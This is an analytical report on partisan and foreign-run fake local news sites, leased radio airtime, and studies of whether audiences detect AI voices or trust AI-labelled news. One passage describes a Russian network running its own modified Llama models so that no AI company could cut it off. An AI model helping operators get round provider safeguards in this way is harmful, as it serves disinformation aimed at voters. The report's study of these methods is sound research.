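The largest American network belongs to Metric Media, whose owner, Brian Timpone, previously ran a company that supplied newspapers with local stories under false bylines. The Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University's journalism school, reported that Metric Media and related networks grew from about 450 sites in late 2019 to more than 1,200 by August 2020, ahead of that year's presidential election. The New York Times found that political groups and public relations firms had directed many of the stories. Timpone says his sites have no political leaning and that critics misrepresent them.

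For *Local Journalism without Journalists*, Royal and Napoli (2020) collected the output of 999 of these outlets over 78 days. Software had generated 97% of about 217,000 different articles, and nearly two-thirds of the outlets published nothing by a human writer. The method predated ChatGPT. A program inserted public data, such as petrol prices or campaign donations, into a fixed text, so the stories for two towns might differ by only a few words. A site that relied entirely on this method could not tell residents how their council had voted.

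Metric Media has claimed to publish over five million articles a month. Royal and Napoli's count averages about 83,000 a month, or fewer than three a day for each site. The company may be counting every copy of a template story separately.

Most of the automated articles behind the 97% figure were dull and harmless, so the figure is not a measure of propaganda. The remaining 3% still came to about 6,500 articles. What Works' *Fake news* (2021) reports that statewide sites made up only 5% of the network but produced around 45% of the network's displayed content on an average day. The network also gave unusually heavy coverage to alleged electoral fraud in states where Donald Trump was contesting the 2020 result.

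Cordeiro's *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, a longer study that Canada's broadcasting regulator published in 2026, covers July 2019 to January 2024. In the study, software rated 62% of about 7,500 article summaries as neutral in tone, 27% as positive and 11% as negative. Posting on the network's Facebook pages jumped in October and November 2020 and again in autumn 2022, around national elections.

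The sample is small, at about seven articles per site over four and a half years, and tone is a poor guide to bias because a neutrally worded list of crimes can still favour one party. Cordeiro also sees a conservative agenda in stories about census figures and fuel prices, which any local paper might print. The surges around elections are better evidence, especially because output fell afterwards. An ordinary newspaper also covers more politics before an election, but it keeps reporting once the election is over. The Tow Center found that the sites published far less between the 2020 election and President Biden's inauguration, and that several related networks were dormant by June 2021.

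Metric Media also bought a real newspaper in Mount Vernon, Ohio. The paper went several days without reporting a broken water main, though residents had been told to boil their water, according to the Center for Health Journalism. A Republican member of the city council described the paper as "basically just a bunch of press releases".

In Illinois, related companies mailed printed papers to voters. One of these papers, the DuPage Policy Journal, filled two pages with photographs of men, mostly Black and Latino, who it said would leave prison under a new bail law. A password-protected website let political operatives submit articles for about 30 Illinois sites to publish word for word.

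### Local papers for both parties

The California Courier, a news site, has the same name as a 67-year-old newspaper for Armenian Americans. The newspaper's owner first heard of the site when a reporter contacted him. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* reports that the site doesn't disclose who owns it, although its Facebook page says "Our mission is transparency". One of the site's few named writers describes himself as a content creator for the Lincoln Media Foundation. The foundation is affiliated with the Lincoln Club, a group of conservative donors in Orange County. None of them answered requests for comment.

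The foundation's annual revenue rose from just over $400,000 in 2021 to nearly $4 million in 2024, more than the club's own, according to The Markup's *It was John Wayne’s political club* (2026). Max Read of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks online extremism, had earlier linked the foundation to sites such as The Angeleno and The Keystone Courier. Some of these sites mentioned Lincoln Media deep in their privacy policies.

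A site called the Alaska Navigator ran an opinion piece saying Senator Dan Sullivan had earned another term. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* traced the site to One Nation, a group that doesn't disclose its donors and had given over $70 million to Senate Republicans' main campaign fund.

Democrats use similar methods. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan*, Tow Center researchers identified more than sixty sites that resembled Ohio local news and belonged to networks aligned with one party or the other. TiffinOhio, named after a small city in north-west Ohio, mostly republishes stories from established newsrooms, and its own articles largely criticise Republicans. Its publisher, Dylan Poe, uses his real name and has worked on Democratic campaigns. The researchers couldn't verify the identities of his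 four reporters, and his company's registered address is an apartment in Chicago.

When the Republican candidate for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy, released an advert featuring his opponent's estranged mother, the Buckeye Bulletin paid to promote the video on Facebook. TiffinOhio covered the Republican backlash against it. An Ohioan who saw both might have thought two local papers disagreed. The Los Angeles Times later connected the Bulletin to the Lincoln Media Foundation.

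Courier Newsroom, which favours Democrats, is harder to classify. It told Fortune (2022) that critics were confusing it with "actual so-called pink-slime operations", and it says on its website that it prioritises hiring journalists who live in the places it covers. Columbia Journalism Review's *The rise of partisan local newsrooms* distinguishes pink slime networks from partisan newsrooms, some of which produce original reporting. A partisan paper that sends a named reporter to council meetings and corrects its mistakes is more accountable than the California Courier, even if it never criticises its own party.

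Both sides pay to promote their articles to voters. The 2022 figures below are from NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2022), which used Meta's public library of political adverts. The later figures are from The Markup, Columbia Journalism Review and Demokraatti's *Poliittiset mainossivustot hämäävät USA-välivaalien äänestäjiä* (2026), a Finnish version of a report by the news agency AFP.

| Outlet or network | Favours | Period | Spending on Facebook and Instagram ads |
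|---|---|---|---|
| Courier Newsroom | Democrats | January to 22 October 2022 | $2.33 million |
| The Main Street Sentinel | Democrats | January to 22 October 2022 | $1.2 million |
| Metric Media | Republicans | January to 22 October 2022 | $276,000 |
| The American Independent | Democrats | January to 22 October 2022 | $132,500 |
| California Courier | Republicans | 2021 to the end of 2025 | Over $80,000 |
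| One Nation and The American Independent, combined | One party each | January to August 2026 | Over $800,000 |
| TiffinOhio, paid for by Democratic groups | Democrats | Early August to 3 November 2026 | Over $1 million |

Outlets that favour Democrats bought 93% of the 2022 advertising in the table, although Metric Media had far more sites than the other three. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of each party's effort.

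### How many pink slime sites there are

In June 2024, NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* counted 1,265 pink slime sites and 1,213 daily newspapers in the United States. It concluded that a website claiming to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake. Demokraatti reports that by October 2026 there were nearly 1,200 pink slime sites, about twenty of them new that year, and fewer than 1,000 dailies.

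Most American newspapers are weeklies, so the comparison with dailies is misleading. The Medill Local News Initiative counts roughly 5,400 papers in all. Pink slime sites make up about 18% of the total when combined with these papers, and less if one adds television stations and local news websites. NewsGuard's list also includes Courier Newsroom and States Newsroom, a nonprofit with reporters in state capitals.

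The number of American-run sites seems to have hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, although Demokraatti describes rapid growth in recent years. NewsGuard had already counted 1,202 sites by spring 2023. Of the 1,265 in 2024, 64 belonged to a Russian operation, which leaves 1,201. The total has since fallen slightly. The comparison with daily newspapers changed because more than 200 dailies disappeared.

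Operators choose their locations with elections in mind. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) found that 45% of the sites targeted swing states. The seven states that most analysts considered competitive in 2024 have about 18% of the US population, or only 29% if Florida and Ohio are included.

### John Mark Dougan's American newspapers

The 64 Russian sites had names such as The Boston Times and The Miami Chronicle. NewsGuard identified them as part of a network of 167 sites, which it traced to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. Like Metric Media's sites, they mixed a few political stories in with ordinary news, but they used AI to rewrite the ordinary news and made up some of the political stories.

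Dougan denies working for the Russian government. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on documents showing that a Russian military intelligence officer had paid him, and the European Union sanctioned him in December 2025.

The network kept growing after it was exposed. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future, which calls it CopyCop, reported that the network had added at least 200 sites since March. The new sites were aimed at France and Canada as well as the United States, and some posed as fact-checkers. The operators had also begun running their own modified versions of Meta's freely downloadable Llama models, so no AI company could cut them off by closing an account.

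### Paperwall and the Savannah Time

In February 2024, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries. It called the network Paperwall and attributed it to Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen, China. Most pages copied real local news or carried press releases. Among these, the operators placed articles from Chinese state media and attacks on Beijing's critics, some of which they later deleted.

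Google announced in November 2024 that it had blocked more than 1,000 sites run by Haimai and three similar firms from Google News and Discover since 2022. A commercial firm may run such a network for several clients, and it can be hard to tell whether a government ordered a particular article or a salesman initiated it.

Iran's best-documented local site was the Savannah Time, which presented itself as a conservative outlet in Savannah, Georgia. Microsoft exposed it in August 2024 along with several others, including a left-leaning site that insulted Trump, so the operation was targeting readers on both the left and the right. A week later, OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts used to write articles for the operation. It found that most of the operation's social media posts had received few or no likes, shares or comments. Posing as an individual takes less work than maintaining a newspaper, and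 by June 2025 OpenAI was reporting that people linked to the same operation were using ChatGPT to write short social media posts as supposed residents of the United States, Britain and Ireland.

Foreign operations may now be less likely to be exposed. In February 2025, the US Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, which leaves more of the work of finding them to companies and university researchers. Finding few new sites would therefore be weak evidence that foreign governments had stopped making them.

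### Renting an American radio station

China's state broadcaster, China Radio International (CRI), reached American listeners through ordinary licensed stations. In 2015, Reuters revealed that at least 33 stations in 14 countries were carrying CRI programmes through companies 60% owned by a CRI subsidiary. One of the stations was WCRW, outside Washington. When ten countries criticised China for building artificial islands in the South China Sea, an analyst on WCRW blamed unnamed "external forces" for the tension, and the station didn't mention the islands. US law restricted foreign ownership of licences, but a licensee could lease out nearly all its airtime.

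Russia's arrangement near Kansas City was more open. In January 2020, KCXL, a small station in Liberty, Missouri, began carrying the Russian state's Radio Sputnik for six hours a day under Sputnik's own name. A Florida broker paid $324,000 for three years of airtime, which is $108,000 a year, or about $49 an hour. The station didn't have to fill those hours itself. For comparison, each independent station in the earlier example made a profit of only $150,000. Sputnik went off the air in the US in October 2024, after the US government imposed sanctions on its parent organisation.

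The FCC responded to such leases in 2021 with a foreign sponsorship rule. If a foreign government or its agent pays for or supplies a leased programme, the station must say so on air and name the country at the beginning and end of the programme, and at least once an hour during longer ones. At first, stations also had to check the people leasing their airtime against two federal lists, but an appeals court struck down that requirement in 2022. The FCC replaced it in 2024 with a choice between signed certifications and evidence that the customer had checked the lists.

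This rule would have required WCRW to name China. But it depends heavily on truthful answers from whoever leases the time, and it doesn't cover websites or streams. KBSF had no transmitter, so it could call itself a television station without telling the FCC anything.

### How many people these outlets reach

Few people seem to visit pink slime sites on purpose. In June 2021, the Tow Center assigned 90 people with an interest in local news a Metric Media site near them, and none had come across it before. The participants weren't a random sample, but if they had been, the result would suggest that fewer than about 3% of such people knew their local site. A Stanford-led team logged the browsing of some 1,200 Americans around the 2020 election and estimated that 3.7% of adults had visited at least one pink slime site. That would be millions of people, but the estimate rests on fewer than fifty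 visitors in the sample.

Cordeiro found that a typical post on Metric Media's Facebook pages got a handful of likes and perhaps one or two shares. Many pages had only a few dozen to a few hundred followers. These counts exclude paid promotion, through which most voters probably see this material. At an assumed price of $20 per thousand views, the million dollars behind TiffinOhio would have bought 50 million views, more than five for every adult in Ohio. Many of those people would have seen only a headline and a local-sounding name.

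The Tow Center's researchers once expected poor quality to hold these networks back. They now write in Columbia Journalism Review that partisan news has become "a predominant force in political campaigning". The advertising totals show that campaigns and donors think partisan news is worth paying for, but they are weaker evidence that it works.

A planted story can reach far more people than the site that published it. In 2023, a Dougan site called DC Weekly helped spread an invented report that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million. Members of Congress then repeated the claim while debating aid to Ukraine. Nobody could have predicted this from DC Weekly's traffic. Such cases can't show how often the method works, because researchers are more likely to notice the few fabrications that spread than the hundreds that nobody shares.

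Chatbots also spread these outlets' stories. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in June 2024 with questions about false stories from Dougan's network, they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. Ordinary users would have encountered fewer falsehoods, because NewsGuard asked about stories it already knew to be false. In 2026 it asked leading chatbots about the midterm elections, and almost half of the answers cited a pink slime site, according to Columbia Journalism Review. That figure counts citations whether or not the cited articles were accurate, and it would be less alarming if many of them were accurate articles by States Newsroom's reporters.

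There is even less evidence on whether fake local outlets change opinions. Cordeiro did not measure opinion change, and no study described here links a fake local outlet to a change in votes. Democrat Amy Acton won the Ohio governor's race in November 2026, but both parties had lookalike sites there, and the sites' effect cannot be separated from that of conventional adverts and other influences.

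### What AI made cheaper

Metric Media had automated 97% of its output two years before ChatGPT appeared, but its templates needed tables of data. A language model can instead rewrite any article in any tone. In 2024, Jack Brewster of NewsGuard wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had paid $105, as an experiment, for a partisan Ohio news site that could publish thousands of AI-written articles a day.

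The best evidence from a real operation concerns DC Weekly. Researchers at Clemson University found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. In a survey experiment, its AI-era articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, though many of the earlier ones were copied from other outlets.

The savings from using AI to write articles matter less to groups that buy advertising. Metric Media's network paid freelancers between $3 and $36 a job, according to the New York Times. At those rates, the roughly 6,500 human-written articles in Royal and Napoli's sample would have cost between $20,000 and $234,000. A language model could rewrite the same number for about $156 at the prices used earlier for commercial sites. But Metric Media spent $276,000 on Meta adverts in less than ten months of 2022, and AI doesn't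 make those adverts cheaper.

Foreign operators probably gain more from cheap writing than American campaigns do. Meta requires people who buy political adverts in the United States to confirm their identity and location, so an operator in Moscow can't easily use adverts to promote his articles. He depends on other people to share them, and cheap writing lets him plant many stories in the hope that one spreads widely.

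## Whether audiences notice synthetic outlets and trust them

People may accept a synthetic outlet because they don't realise it is synthetic, or because they realise and don't mind. A warning label might help in the first case but would make little difference in the second.

### Choosing between a real local site and a fake one

Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, showed people traditional news sites and algorithmically produced pink slime sites, and 46% preferred the algorithmic sites, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert*. Some participants first received a tip sheet telling them to check bylines and look for information about the site. They used those cues, but 41% of them still preferred the algorithmic sites.

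Random choice would have given the algorithmic sites 50%, so the real ones had only a slight advantage. The magazine doesn't give the sample size, and in a small sample a drop from 46% to 41% could easily be chance. The experiment also measured preference, so it doesn't show whether readers could tell which sites were algorithmic. A reader might see that a site has no reporters and still prefer it because it is easier to read. Yale Alumni Magazine suggests that pink slime sites appeal to readers partly because, unlike struggling local papers, they can do without intrusive adverts.

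Readers grow more suspicious with time. Columbia Journalism Review reports on a Tow Center study in which ninety people followed a Metric Media site for six days. Only about a dozen noticed any bias at the start, but by the end roughly a third said their site had a conservative bias. Their final impressions were overwhelmingly negative, and most rated the sites untrustworthy, yet a very narrow majority called the coverage fair and balanced. These people had agreed to evaluate a site, whereas someone who sees one headline on Facebook has much less to go on.

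### Telling a cloned voice from a human one

Most people can no longer reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with software from ElevenLabs, the company that also supplied the voice of CADA's host Thy. They played single clips, half real and half cloned, to 300 people. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

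Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener judged a clone and its source to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for recordings of two people with similar voices.

A radio listener has some advantages over these participants. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and people judged longer ones more accurately. The voices also belonged to strangers, so someone who has heard the same host every morning for years might be better at detecting a clone of that host, though familiarity wouldn't help with an invented one. But participants in the first test knew that some voices were fake and had heard examples, while most radio listeners aren't trying to detect fakes.

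False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 5 of every 100 radio hosts are synthetic. A listener with average accuracy would suspect 3 of those 5 but also 31 of the 95 humans, so about nine in ten of her suspicions would be wrong.

Listeners didn't do much better in other tests. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which people spotted about 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand hardly helped. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners took a clone for its source 59% of the time, well below the earlier result. The two studies used different recordings and listeners, so the lower figure doesn't mean that cloning has got worse. *VIPBench* had 1,290 listeners, but the ten most active supplied 30% of the judgments.

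*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst performance. Its 22 participants classified 16 recordings of scam calls and scored 37.5% on average, lower than guessing would give. Only two people had recorded the human versions, reading a script with every "um" written in, so they may have sounded stilted. The more useful finding is that participants relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which software can now imitate, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

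People sometimes rate AI-generated faces as more human than photographs of real ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of synthetic voices. Voice clones sounded realistic, but listeners did not rate them as more human than real voices.

### What a label changes

If people can't detect AI, disclosing its use seems the obvious remedy. Three large experiments tested this by giving people the same articles. Two varied whether the articles had a label, and the third varied the pictures.

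In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon used real AI-generated articles about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders and the investigation of President Biden's son, and attributed them to an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) made an article about universal basic income look like a BBC page. Half the participants saw a line at the end attributing it to ChatGPT. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) took a real article from The Conversation, where academics write for the public, and varied the picture. Readers saw either the original agency photograph or a close AI copy, with or without a credit. They could then sign up for the site's newsletter.

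| Experiment | Participants | What changed | What did not change significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toff and Simon | 1,483 in the US | Trust in the outlet fell from 5.9 to 5.5 out of 10 | Ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 in Britain | Perceived accuracy fell by 0.16 on a five-point scale, and interest in the policy also fell | Support for the policy, and concern about misinformation online |
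| Adena and colleagues | 2,870 in the UK | More people recognised the AI picture as AI when it had a label | Newsletter sign-ups, which stayed between 36.5% and 39.3% |

The first two results differ on accuracy. British readers thought the labelled article was less accurate, while Americans gave only the outlet lower ratings. The British sample is better because Wang and colleagues drew it from a panel recruited at random addresses, whereas the American participants had signed up to a survey website and were younger and more liberal than the US population. The name Intelligent Press may also have made some of the Americans suspect AI even without a label, which would make the label's effect look smaller.

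Both effects are small and fairly consistent with other research. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required.

Labelling news as AI-generated can mislead readers as well as inform them. Suppose a council postpones its vote on a swimming pool. Readers might trust a correct AI-drafted report a little less because it is labelled, while an unlabelled site that wrongly reports the pool's closure would lose no trust. Wang and colleagues raise this risk but didn't test it.

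More detailed disclosure doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, long disclosures about AI use and human oversight led readers to check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred detail. Listing sources worked better. When Toff and Simon linked to the original reports below an article, the AI label no longer had much effect on trust. This would suit a newsletter that links to a council recording but would be awkward for a site that copies other outlets, since the list would send readers to the originals.

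Newsrooms have also tested AI labels on their own stories. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* covers a project with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that combined surveys with two experiments. Most people surveyed said a disclosure made them trust the story less, but the experimental results were more mixed, according to Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*. People who used AI more in their own lives reacted more favourably.

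That last result and one from Britain suggest that the penalty might shrink as AI becomes familiar. In the British study, a short explanation of generative AI before the article reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Wang and colleagues collected their data in mid-2024, when about half the people they asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so repeating the study today could produce a different result.

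### Why a publisher might stay silent

More than 80% of the participants in Toff and Simon's study said news organisations should tell readers when they use AI, but on average they rated an outlet lower when it did. The drop was largest among those who already trusted the news and knew most about how journalists work, who are presumably also the most likely to subscribe to a local paper.

Suppose a label lowers trust in an outlet by 0.4 points every time, and getting caught without one would lower it by two points, a number invented for illustration. An outlet that stays silent then loses less trust on average as long as its chance of getting caught is below 20%. The chance is probably far lower than that for a small newspaper, which may help explain why Russell and colleagues found so few disclosures. The University of Virginia's Darden School of Business reports that Business Insider told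 its journalists they could draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers.

An anonymous site has even less reason to be honest about using AI than an outlet with a reputation to protect, because its owner can abandon the name and start another. Voluntary labels therefore penalise mainly the reputable outlets. A legal duty to label would do the same if regulators couldn't enforce it against anonymous sites.

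However, the case for not disclosing AI use rests on trust ratings. In the one experiment in the table that measured something closer to behaviour, a label under the AI picture did not noticeably reduce newsletter sign-ups. A paper that charges for subscriptions shouldn't rely too heavily on this result, because signing up was free and the label applied to a picture rather than a whole article.

### What people say, and who paid to ask them

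In 2025, only 12% of people surveyed in six countries said they were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) carried out the survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, with funding from Denmark's National Center for AI in Society and the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Neither funder obviously gains from a particular answer. People were more comfortable when humans led the work and AI helped with tasks such as editing and translation. They expected a larger role for AI to make news cheaper and faster to produce but less trustworthy.

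The Reuters Institute's larger annual survey covers about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories, and Google and the BBC have sponsored it in past years. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts trust in answers from AI chatbots at 20%, against 37% for news in general. The question was about chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the result is only a rough guide to how people would feel about an AI-written local paper. The Decoder reports that trust is higher, at 44%, among people who use chatbots for news, though those who distrusted them would presumably have stopped using them.

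The best-known radio figure comes from a survey of 1,500 country music fans that Strategic Solutions Research conducted for the Country Radio Seminar, an industry event. Media Confidential's *CRS* (2026) reports that 57% preferred playlists chosen by people, 10% preferred playlists chosen by AI, and a third chose neither. Radio Ink's *Study* reported the preference for people as "nearly six to one" when the researchers presented the results again in June 2026. Everyone surveyed already listened to the radio for at least half an hour on three days a week, so the sample excluded people who had left radio for streaming. The researchers advised stations to tell listeners about their human programmers, which their audience of radio executives would welcome.

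The question was also about playlists rather than hosts. Fans ranked live presenters second only to the choice of songs, but many might be satisfied with a voice-tracked presenter in another state if she sounded live.

Futuri, which sells synthetic hosts, says 21% of radio listeners in its own survey believe they already listen to an AI-powered station, and takes this as a sign that audiences expect AI on the radio. But it admits that nowhere near that many stations use AI. The number is better evidence of confusion than of acceptance, since it includes people who wrongly think their human host is a machine. Futuri also advises stations not to trick listeners, and cites two Mid-West Family stations that identify their overnight hosts as AI.

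### What people do

Stated dislike of AI often doesn't predict behaviour. Eight in ten of the country music fans in the playlist survey also use streaming services, where software chooses many of the songs. Radio programmers use scheduling software too, so the distinction between human and AI playlists is less clear than the survey question suggested.

Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in principle, according to University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). But in an experiment, people rated an AI-generated song, within 60 seconds of hearing it, as highly as those who had been told it was human-made. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it. A station could therefore keep listeners who are reluctant to recommend it, and the station wouldn't see that reluctance in its ratings until its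 audience failed to grow.

Attitudes to AI music have become more hostile. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Luminate, an entertainment data company that sells research to the industry, found net interest fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. Greater familiarity may make people more tolerant of AI labels in news, but it doesn't seem to be making them like AI songs more.

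In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 62% of people worried about telling real news from fake online. Only 22% trusted news on social media, yet social media and video networks had become the most widely used news source, at 54%. Convenience matters more to most people than trust, which helps explain how Good Daily's newsletters gained so many subscribers, though some subscribers may not have known how the newsletters were made.

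There is hardly any behavioural evidence on synthetic radio hosts apart from Entravision's ambiguous ratings. A station group could test how these hosts affect listening by using them on a randomly chosen half of its comparable stations and publishing the ratings for all of those stations a year later.

### Do fake outlets lower trust in real ones?

A resident who discovers that the local paper she has been reading is a political front might become warier of every local paper, but she might also value a genuine one more.

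The experiment with pictures provides the most direct evidence that real outlets suffer. When Adena and colleagues showed readers the genuine, uncredited photograph, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, slightly more than the 45.8% who said so of the unlabelled AI copy. Adding the photographer's credit reduced the error only to 42.9%. Readers who thought a picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if the picture was real.

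Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but their experiment randomly assigned pictures rather than beliefs. Readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI. Participants also answered the question about the picture after deciding on the newsletter, so some may have been justifying their choice. The experiment does show that people suspect real photographs about as often as fakes. Similarly, listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study took about a third of the real speakers for clones.

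Two results point the other way. In the British experiment, reading one article labelled as AI-generated didn't make people more worried about misinformation in general. In a field study by Campante and others, which Adena and colleagues cite, drawing readers' attention to AI-generated misinformation increased their use of a news outlet. Fear of fake content can evidently lead people to use a source they trust.

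National trends don't establish whether fake outlets are reducing trust in real ones. Trust in news fell by three percentage points in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, to its lowest level since 2015. In the United States it fell to 25%. The institute attributes much of the decline to politics and to the growing share of news that people get through platforms they distrust. Trust in the most widely used brands held up better, which is hard to explain if fakes were discrediting real outlets generally. But most of those brands are large organisations that readers are unlikely to confuse with an unknown site. A weekly paper with a name like the Courier is easier to imitate and has less chance to correct readers who confuse it with a fake.

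None of these studies exposed people to a fake local outlet, told them it was fake, and then measured their trust in the real local paper, so the evidence for or against a spillover is weak. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could assign residents a nearby site, as the Tow Center did, reveal its owner to a random half of them, and then offer everyone a subscription to the town's real newspaper.
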